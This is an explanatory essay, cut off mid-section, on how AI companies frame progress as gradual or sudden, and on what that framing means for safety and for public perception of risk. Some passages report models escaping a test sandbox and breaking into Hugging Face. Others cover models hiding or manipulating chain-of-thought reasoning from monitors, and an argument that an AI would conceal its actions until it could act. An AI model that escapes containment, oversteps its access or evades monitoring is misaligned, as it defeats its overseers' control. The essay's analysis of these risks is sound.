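# How AI companies describe progress as gradual or sudden, and how this affects perceived risk

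## What gradual and sudden mean when people describe AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly over the past decade, and the organisations that build, sell and regulate them describe that improvement in different ways. Some use a gradualist framing, in which AI improves in small steps and each step prepares people for the next. Others use a discontinuous framing, in which progress includes a jump that earlier systems do not prepare anyone for. The difference matters for safety because if each system resembles the last, a company can release one, watch what goes wrong and fix it before the next arrives. If a jump is coming, that approach may fail when the stakes are highest. The choice of framing may also affect how dangerous the public thinks AI is, which researchers can test with experiments.

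Most descriptions of AI progress as gradual or sudden combine claims about its shape (whether it is smooth or has abrupt breaks), its speed (how soon AI will reach some level) and the size of its effects (how much society will change). You can infer little about one of these from the others. People usually call very large effects "transformative", whether they arrive gradually or suddenly.

A sudden jump in AI performance can be unimportant. For Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues searched the literature for dramatic leaps in performance and found only a few. One was the leap by OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems, which had little effect on the world. Gradual progress can also be fast or slow, since a smooth curve could reach human level in three years if it is steep or in fifty if it is shallow.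 And gradual progress can lead to drastic change. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI calls progress continuous but still expects a world more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s.

Writers often confuse whether change is gradual or sudden with how large it is. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the view of AI as a successor to steam, electricity and computing with the view of AI as "a transformative rupture rather than an incremental advance". But electricity spread over decades and still transformed nearly everything. A reader who accepts the contrast will assume that gradual change is modest.

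### Smooth relative to what?

The same progress can look gradual or sudden depending on what the chart's horizontal axis measures. Suppose a company's models gain one point on a test each time the company doubles its computing power, and it goes from one data centre to eight in one month. A chart of scores over time would show a jump of three points that month, while a chart of scores against computing power would show the earlier trend continuing.

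Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on this distinction. Shah and colleagues call their premise "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will "scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with computing power, research effort and data. They do not assume that progress will be smooth or predictable over calendar time. The word "approximate" allows some surprises, provided that a model does not go from incapable to reliable at a task in one step, that surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and that each is limited to a narrow skill.

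Progress relative to calendar time and progress relative to inputs would differ most if AI systems did a growing share of the research that produces the next AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that AI with expert research skills would bring a large jump relative to calendar time. Their premise that progress is continuous relative to inputs would still hold, because the AI systems' labour counts as research effort, which would also have risen sharply. A company can therefore promise continuous progress and expect very sudden change within a year without contradicting itself. How reassuring that promise is depends on whether safety work speeds up as well. The DeepMind plan calls for AI to do much of that work, but legislatures and schools have no comparable plan for keeping up.

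A simple growth model, which the same paper takes from the economics of research, shows how a curve with no break in it can run away. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, and let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Then *A* grows at the rate

*dA/dt = k · A^γ*

where *k* is a constant and γ (gamma) depends on how much extra research effort yields and on how fast new ideas get harder to find. If γ equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. If γ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. At a γ of 1.5 each takes about 71% as long, so if the first doubling lasts a year, all the later ones, however many, fit into the following two years and five months. On paper the curve reaches infinity. In practice something would stop it, perhaps a shortage of chips for experiments, which the model ignores. The evidence on returns to software research leaves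 the question open. Runaway growth needs a returns figure above 1. The best data come from computer chess and give 0.83, about one standard error short, while the median estimates for other kinds of software lie above 1 by margins that are not statistically significant.

Some acceleration of this kind has already begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied it at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing AI research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence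 that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" by both its speed and its cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold. Capabilities must be advancing twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the plausible cause must be AI's own research work rather than more computing power. A company that only bought more chips would not meet the threshold, however fast its capabilities advanced.

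### Slow and fast takeoff

AI safety researchers have argued for years about how gradual or sudden takeoff would be. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the best-known definition, from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. At 3% growth a year, the economy needs about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has had in living memory.

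Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse versions of extremely powerful AI first. Those versions would change the world almost as much, so the upheaval would start before the most powerful systems exist, and it would show up in the economy.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, grants that sudden advances always have precursors. He argues that these precursors have little effect and that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." For example, an almost critical nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first critical one. Similarly, an AI has reason to lie low while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, but has reason to act once it can hide all of it.

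The main disagreement is over whether a system with 95% of the technology would have close to 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees are the standard counterexample, since their brains are similar to ours but they have built nothing comparable to human technology. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that a small change in design can open up many fields of competence at once, whatever the designer was aiming for. Both positions allow ability to increase gradually, but they differ on how ability translates into impact, and a chart of test scores cannot show which is right.

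Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast can depend on what is measured. The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI improves steadily but makes up too small a part of the economy to have a noticeable effect until it is nearly transformative. Economic output would then speed up suddenly even though the technology had improved gradually. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson instead measures takeoff by how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Shah and colleagues report that Davidson's median estimate was three years.

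"Slow" is also a confusing word for this. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon complained that listeners take it to mean "later". A smooth takeoff may well be quicker, because AI contributes to AI development all along instead of only at the end. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", and expected "slow" and "fast" to mislead policymakers.

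Timelines are forecasts of the date by which AI will reach a stated level. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though companies define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reviews the forecasts, points out that an early date does not imply a sharp takeoff afterwards. It also describes a third camp, which expects lasting bottlenecks to limit the pace no matter how much research AI does.

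### A measure that doubles every four months

Forecasters usually call progress continuous when a new result fits the earlier trend. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes this from "slow and gradual" progress. Progress that follows the trend can still be very fast.

Suppose the longest task an AI system can finish, measured by the time a person would need for it, starts at one hour and doubles every four months. After a year, or three doublings, it reaches 8 hours, and after two years it reaches 64. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the value by equal amounts, these points form a straight line, and no month stands out as a jump.

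Somebody who checks once a year sees something else: an hour, then a working day, then more than a week and a half of work. Somebody who asks only whether AI can do a full 40-hour week gets the answer "no" for 21 months and then "yes". The last doubling, from 32 hours to 64, adds more than all the earlier ones put together. (Many people also underestimate where such curves lead, a tendency called exponential growth bias.)

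METR's "time horizon" is a real counterpart to the example. It measures how long humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since its data begin, and less for the years from 2023 on. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 8-fold if it doubles every four months.

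The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the newsletter Understanding AI noted a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, wide enough to include both an unremarkable improvement and a startling one.

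A straight line on this chart also doesn't mean that the work gets harder at an even rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. The trend may also end. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits the general pattern of the same data with a model of two technologies, base models and the reasoning methods added to them, in which exponential growth ends unless new breakthroughs keep arriving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Newsroom America reported that gains on tasks a computer can check were still exponential, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them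 were useful.

Scoring rules can also produce a jump. If a ten-step problem earns credit only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time passes about 11% of such problems. At 90% it passes 35%, and at 99% it passes 90%. Shah and colleagues report that many sudden gains in the literature become smooth when researchers give partial credit. They also acknowledge that users usually want the whole answer, so the measure that shows the jump may be the one that matters.

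### How experiments isolate the effect of a description

Researchers usually use survey experiments to test how these descriptions affect the people who hear them. They recruit a sample, randomly assign each person to read one of several texts, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment spreads the young, the anxious and the well informed roughly evenly across the groups, so if one group is more worried than another by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference. Researchers call a change in opinion a framing effect when it comes from how a matter is described or which side of it is stressed.

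*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) defines equivalence frames as logically equivalent ways of presenting the same information. Cost per month and cost per year are one example, and "doubles every four months" and "grows eightfold every year" would be another. Emphasis frames pick out different aspects of an issue, as when one text about AI focuses on new medicines and another on lost jobs. They are closer to how politicians and companies talk, and about nine in ten frames in political experiments are of this kind. But they give the groups in an experiment different information, so a difference in the groups' answers may come from the content rather than the wording. Equivalence frames reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a speaker's choice of words can itself convey information. For example, someone who reports that a third of voters oppose a plan probably does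 not like it much.

Messages that describe AI progress as gradual or sudden rarely present the same information in different words, because small steps and a jump are different predictions about the future. If the predicted jump also comes sooner or causes more upheaval, readers could be reacting to the timing or the consequences instead of the suddenness. To test whether suddenness alone affects readers, researchers would have to keep the date and consequences the same, or plot the same data in two ways.

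It also matters whether studies then ask about risk perception or policy support. Risk perception is how likely and how serious people judge a harm to be, and how worried they are about it. Policy support is their willingness to back a particular measure. A person can find AI frightening and still think a proposed law is costly or useless, so a rise in worry is not evidence of a rise in support.

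An experiment on other subjects found that wording affected people's worry more than their support for policy. For *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman surveyed 3,510 American adults in January 2020 about school completion, drinking water, marine pollution and access to hospitals. Some read that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital for adequate emergency care, others that 20% live too far away. Across the four subjects, the negative wording raised worry by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale and anger by 0.67. The effect was weaker, at 0.28 points, when people were asked how much priority the government should give the problem. Separate groups read one of the two wordings and then a proposal described as either increasing the good outcome or reducing the bad one. Their support for the proposal was almost the same either way. Because different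 people answered the questions about worry and policy, the researchers could not observe one person growing more worried while holding the same view of the policy. They also could not explain why the effect faded.

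## OpenAI's statements on the shape of progress, 2019 to 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI said that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap but now expected a series of steps, and it concluded that releasing AI models helps to make AI safe. Eighteen months later its chief scientist wrote that no AI developer could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

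In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019) the company attributed the decision to concerns about "malicious applications" and called it an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Over the next nine months it released the model in four sizes, from 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 1.5 billion.

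In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI feared that people might use the larger versions of GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. The company used the months between releases to prepare. In a six-month follow-up, it said it had published a baseline for detecting GPT-2's output and testified in Congress about synthetic text. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model and studied how to detect such text. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse and eventually released every version. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company had hoped to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

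OpenAI was worried about what people would do with one particular model, and none of these reasons depends on whether AGI will arrive gradually or suddenly.

### From hoping for a gradual transition to expecting one

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". It argued that the world should get there gradually so that people and institutions would have time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. The company hoped to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right" by releasing weaker versions first.

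But OpenAI also thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably be fast in its final stages. It expected that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments, and suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models.

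In 2023, OpenAI's goal was a gradual transition, and releasing models was a way to reach it. By March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI treated continuity as a fact about the technology and as the reason for releasing models. The company said that it "used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment" and now saw the first AGI as one in a series of increasingly useful systems. It wrote that if progress were discontinuous, people could only practise for the AGI moment and treat today's systems with "outsized caution", as it had treated GPT-2. Since it now saw progress as continuous, it concluded that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The 2025 text does not discuss fast final stages or developers slowing down together.

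Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had worked on the GPT-2 release and accused the company of rewriting its history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Brundage called the release "100% consistent" with the later policy, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would be discontinuous. He also suspected that the new account was meant to set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger can stop a release.

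The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the history. OpenAI's earlier researchers may well have expected AGI to arrive suddenly, but the reasons they gave for holding GPT-2 back were about misuse. OpenAI later softened the wording on its page, changing its description of the caution from "disproportionate" to "outsized" and its statement that it "didn't release" GPT-2 to "initially didn't release".

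Jack Clark, who also worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, has drawn a lesson closer to OpenAI's. In a 2024 reflection that Willison quotes, Clark warns that people who imagine future risks have trouble knowing their timing, scale and severity. He calls this a big problem for anyone who uses such risks to justify policy in the present. His warning about the downsides of acting on forecasts is fair, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI believed about AGI in 2019.

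### The argument from continuity to deployment

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public and learning about safety from their use. Its argument for the policy has a few steps:

1. AI progress is continuous, so each system resembles the one before it.
2. People can therefore learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one.
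3. Real-world use teaches them things that theory and laboratory tests cannot.
4. So "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

There are good arguments for this approach. Millions of users will find uses and faults that a company's own testers would never think of. OpenAI said in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it difficult to plan without real-world experience. Some safety methods also need capable models to work on. For example, researchers could not have studied how to monitor AI models' written reasoning before models reasoned in writing.

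The argument is strongest on giving society time to adapt. If OpenAI had kept every model since GPT-2 private and then released its latest one, the technology would have improved just as smoothly, but the public would have encountered seven years of progress in one day. Schools, courts and legislatures start to respond when they see what a system can do, and an early release lets them start while the stakes are low. Withholding models can therefore cause the shock that cautious people want to avoid, especially if development continues in private.

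OpenAI also said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it would probably test the model in secure settings, and might give access only to trusted users or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

Still, the conclusion requires more than continuity. Lessons from one model have to carry over to the next. The steps between models have to be small enough, and far enough apart in time, for people to respond to one before the next arrives. And people have to be able to repair what goes wrong.

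### Do lessons carry over?

Lessons from one AI model often apply to later ones. OpenAI learned from the first version of GPT-3 how to make models follow instructions, and that work led to ChatGPT. But the company calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. MIRI's response, published as the view of a single author, cites a blunter OpenAI statement from 2023. OpenAI said then that its alignment techniques (its methods for getting AI to do what people intend) would not scale to superintelligence, because they rely on human supervision and humans cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. If that is right, a method can work on every model up to some point and fail on the next, even when progress is gradual.

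The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz based his objection on such points, which he calls phase changes. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he agrees that AI will not go instantly from being useless to improving itself. He uses "phase change" to mean a change between two models that makes the old precautions stop working or no longer match the new threats. He expects the most important phase changes to come when the same abilities that defeat the safety methods also make their failure far more dangerous.

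As evidence he lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research, which all felt to him like plausible cases of discontinuous progress. This is the weaker part of his case, since a feeling of novelty is a poor measure and Shah and colleagues found few dramatic leaps in the literature. But the main objection holds even if every test score rises smoothly, because gradual improvement can still lead to a sudden failure. A burglar who gets slightly better each week can eventually open a lock that had previously stopped him.

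Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, provided that developers also use it to find out when to stop. He thinks GPT-2 is a good example. Its public release turned out to have no effect, but nobody knew that beforehand, and the staged process let OpenAI find out while it could still stop.

### Is there time to respond?

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with minor changes each time. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would fit this pattern, because some systems could differ significantly from earlier ones.

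More frequent releases would make the steps smaller, but they would not give anyone more time. Let *D* be the time in which some measure of AI ability doubles and *T* the time that a response takes, such as a study, a security fix or a law. By the time the response is ready, AI will have improved by a factor of

*2^(T/D)*

By this formula, if ability doubles every four months and a response takes a year, ability grows eightfold during the response, however many models the company releases. Ability would grow almost fivefold during a staged release as long as GPT-2's, which took nine months. With the longer doubling time of 196 days that METR estimated for its whole data set, it would grow about 2.6-fold over the same nine months.

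These delays are realistic. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A company can patch a fault in its own product much faster, so the premise is more plausible for product safety than for law or education.

Deployment may also shorten the time society has to adapt. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered most as a "starting gun" that drew money and attention into AI. If so, the release that started society adapting to AI also sped up AI development. OpenAI's argument holds only if the benefit of adapting earlier outweighs the harm of faster development, and the company has not tried to show that it does.

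### Can failures be repaired?

That depends heavily on how a company releases a model. If users reach it through the company's servers, the company can change it or switch it off. Once the model's weights (its parameters) are public, anyone can copy them and the company can't recall them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts that Stability AI tried to begin with a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later. OpenAI has also moved towards open release. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, on plans for a "very capable" open language model, the company's first since GPT-2.

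OpenAI addresses the danger of a single failure by stacking safeguards, so that all of them would have to fail before an accident happened. If four safeguards each miss one failure in ten and fail independently, one failure in 10,000 gets through, but if the skill that defeats one also defeats the others, one in ten does. Mowshowitz expects something close to the second case with very capable models, and thinks the four safeguards may be worth one extra chance at most.

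OpenAI acknowledges that some failures may be irreparable. The same statement lists possible outcomes as severe as an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Learning by trial and error is a sensible way to handle the milder risks on that list, but it cannot work for a loss that is irrecoverable.

Competition further weakens the argument. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI said in April 2025 it might release riskier models if a rival had already done so. Such a release would depend more on the rival's standards than on what OpenAI had learned from its previous model.

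### What OpenAI meant by "continuous"

MIRI's response argues that neither sense of the word, on trend or slow and gradual, fits well with OpenAI's forecast of more change than has occurred since the 1500s, and calls the result "doublespeak". It considers the forecast reasonable, but says that it relies on new processes such as recursive self-improvement, not on existing trends. It adds that predictability would not make things safer if the prediction is that "the situation will be insane".

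That charge goes a little too far, since OpenAI's two claims are compatible if progress is continuous relative to inputs and not to calendar time. But the claims don't support the comfort a reader takes from the word "continuous". That comfort depends on progress coming in small steps over the time people have to respond, and OpenAI gave no reason to expect that.

Like Brundage, the MIRI author also complains that OpenAI has the burden of proof backwards. OpenAI admits it is "not yet proven" that AI can help align superintelligence, but proceeds anyway. The author thinks a company that believes its product could cause human extinction must first show that it won't. OpenAI would answer that nobody can gather the evidence without building the systems. This disagreement is about how much danger justifies waiting, so it would remain even if everyone accepted that progress was smooth.

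### The gentle singularity

Three months later, in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the most optimistic account of continuous progress. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. "Singularity" usually means a point at which machine intelligence makes the future unpredictable, but Altman described it as happening "bit by bit", with people soon getting used to each new wonder. He hoped the world would "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Fortune (2025) placed him in the slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff camp.

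Altman wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is "one smooth curve". This is true of any exponential. If ability doubles every year and is 1 today, it was one eighth three years ago and will be 8 three years from now. Because the curve has the same shape at every point, we can't infer from it whether the next stretch will be as manageable as the last.

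The same essay gives a reason to think it won't be. Altman called AI's help with research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. If a normal year of research brings one doubling, a decade's worth brings ten, or roughly a thousandfold improvement. Getting used to the progress of 2020 to 2025 has not prepared people for that pace.

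Altman replies that people can adapt to almost anything. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz answers that nobody adapts to decapitation, or to a competitor who is better at everything. He also argues that Altman sets a low standard when he says the 2030s may not be wildly different "in the most important ways". Altman writes that people will still love their families and swim in lakes, which Mowshowitz points out they also did in 1000 BCE.

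On 25 July 2026 Altman went further, saying on the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and that he expected it to be "hugely positive". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted Altman's singularity, which begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which machine intelligence overtakes humanity in an unmistakable break. Academics at the University of Sydney (2026) disputed that the singularity had begun, citing the 1993 definition by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reported that humans still selected the research goals, so the industry had not yet reached full recursive self-improvement.

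Altman used "singularity", a word for a sudden break, to describe a smooth process, and his audience could easily take him to mean a sudden change. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported his remark as a claim that AI had reached a "long-sought threshold" after which progress might be hard to control.

The timing made that reading more likely. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for material that would help them complete the test. OpenAI shut them down, so in that sense the failure was repairable. But the models escaped during an internal test rather than from a public product, and OpenAI had proposed secure testing in March 2025 for models too risky to release. OpenAI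 said the lesson was that security and safety "must keep pace" with capabilities.

### "An Alien Mind"

Six weeks after the podcast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay with a very different tone. He expects the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and to do more and more of their own development. He is concerned that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

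Much of the essay is about a safety method that is becoming less effective. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this text is called a chain of thought. OpenAI tries to reward only the outcome, not the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the text. People and other AI systems can then read it for signs of those intentions. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good.

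Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He thinks better methods may solve these problems, but he expects limited confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

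All of these changes came step by step, which poses a difficulty for the argument of March 2025. OpenAI learned a valuable lesson from releasing reasoning models, but the lesson became less useful within about two years, without any sudden leap in between. The Hugging Face break-in showed a similar problem with training. Pachocki writes that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

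He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers have common safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. The best argument he knows for continuing quickly is that the world needs powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI, especially in cybersecurity, but he does not accept this as "an excuse for recklessness". Nine days later, Altman also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

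The table sorts OpenAI's statements by what they claim about the shape, speed and size of the change.

| Statement | Shape | Speed | Size of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 release, 2019 | No claim among the reasons for caution | None | Harm from misuse, such as fake news |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023 | A continuum, with a gradual transition as the goal | Probably fast in the final stages | An extremely different world, with extraordinary risks |
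| *How we think about safety and alignment*, March 2025 | Continuous | Transformative effects begin within a few years | More change than since the 1500s |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | "One smooth curve" | Takeoff has started | Vast, but manageable to live through |
| Altman's podcast remarks, July 2026 | No new claim | The singularity is happening now | "Hugely positive" |
| *An Alien Mind*, September 2026 | Steady gains from scaling, with large jumps between generations | Further jumps in the next few years | Human control of the future is at stake |

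Pachocki has not reversed the 2025 view of the shape of progress. He still describes progress as the result of increasing computing power, and treats new algorithms largely as discoveries along the way. He says individual training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI, but over several years AI keeps getting more intelligent as developers scale it up. His "jumps" of "equal or larger magnitude" fit this view, because a smooth exponential would produce them. On a curve that doubles every year, the next three years bring the same proportional gain as the last three, and an absolute gain eight times as large.

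Pachocki no longer assumes that people will be prepared if progress follows a smooth curve. His essay describes continuous progress by the usual forecasting definition, but he expects jumps that nobody is ready for, which brings him close to a discontinuous framing. The steepness of the curve explains only part of his concern. He would have reason to call for a slowdown even at a constant pace, because monitoring is getting weaker and progress in alignment may not outstrip progress in general intelligence. In this respect he has returned to OpenAI's position from 2023, when the company wrote that safety needed to advance faster relative to capability and foresaw that developers might need to slow down together.

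He does not quite contradict the claim that deployment aids safety either. He wants to limit how fast companies build more powerful models, and a company could do that while still releasing the ones it has. He writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he names no test result or level of monitoring that would require it to do so. Without such a threshold, outsiders cannot tell how much the company's plans have changed along with its language.

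## Anthropic's essays and the call to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown about a week after Pachocki did. This was a bigger change of position for Amodei, because in January 2026 he had called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

Amodei has set out his view of AI progress in five essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes the good AI could do, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes its dangers. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) argue for pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

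| Essay | Shape | Speed | Size of effects | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | No instant singularity, because practical limits slow AI down | Powerful AI possible by 2026, with effects over the next 5 to 10 years | Major discoveries in biology come ten times faster or more | No limits on AI development |
| January 2026 | A smooth increase, then a country of geniuses that appears around 2027 | Possibly 1 to 2 years, very probably a few | Perhaps the gravest national security threat in a century | Transparency laws and chip export controls |
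| June 2026 | Exponential in computing power | A year or two if the trend holds | At least as important to geopolitics as nuclear weapons | Mandatory testing, with government power to block releases |
| September 2026 | A curve that has steepened since the summer | Dangerous swarms of AI agents in 6 to 12 months | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, then more | A three-step plan for slowing down |
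| November 2026 | The same feedback loop, which must not run without humans | "Everything is happening faster" | Great good and great harm, with risks that good choices can make "very small" | A law with five parts, including speed limits |

### A smooth curve and a sudden country

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take weeks. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

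When Amodei introduced this image in 2024, he argued that such a country would not transform the world in seconds or days. Cells grow only so fast, some sciences lack data, and chaotic systems are hard to predict however intelligent the forecaster. Laws and habits also take time to change. Amodei expected similar shortages to limit the value of extra intelligence, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. He expected AI to find ways around many of these limits over time.

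In January 2026 he used the image differently. He first described a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" that continues while public opinion swings between despair and excitement. He then asked readers to suppose that a literal country of 50 million geniuses were to "materialize somewhere in the world in ~2027", and to consider how a national security adviser should assess it.

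Smooth progress and the sudden arrival of a "country of geniuses" are partly compatible, because AI models can be copied. If a developer finished training a model and ran a million copies at ten times human speed, they would do as much thinking in a year as ten million people. The ability of the best model can therefore rise smoothly while the number of AI workers with that ability goes from zero to millions at once.

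In Amodei's thought experiment, the country of geniuses appears without any less capable predecessors. But the developer could have run about as many copies of the previous model. If progress is as smooth as Amodei thinks, that model was only a little less capable, so a country of near-geniuses would have existed some months earlier, and a country of good graduates before that. This is Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff, applied to Amodei's analogy. Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect, but only because the geniuses' motives could range from obedient to alien.

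Amodei says that he wants to "jolt people awake", and a line on a chart does that poorly. But a reader who remembers only his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" will picture AI progress as sudden, although his evidence is a steady trend.

The January essay does give better reasons to expect abrupt change. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and Amodei thought that one generation of models might build the next on its own within a year or two. He also expected hidden flaws from training to surface mostly as AI becomes more powerful than people, because the range of things it can do, including deceiving people, then expands radically. That is close to what Mowshowitz calls a phase change. Both reasons could hold even if AI's capabilities improve smoothly. Amodei also expected many effects on society to lag behind the technology. He wrote that AI might outperform everyone within one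 or two years but take up to five years to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs.

For nearly two years, Dario Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has remained one or two years away. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come "as early as 2026", and in June 2026 he wrote that it was likely in a year or two if the scaling laws held. He always hedged these dates, so they are not failed predictions.

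### From transparency to binding rules

In January Amodei wanted regulation to be as light as possible. He argued that rules often backfire, and that they burden people who doubt the risks and may be right. He therefore supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which make large developers disclose their safety practices. If the disclosures showed serious danger, legislators could use that evidence to write stronger rules.

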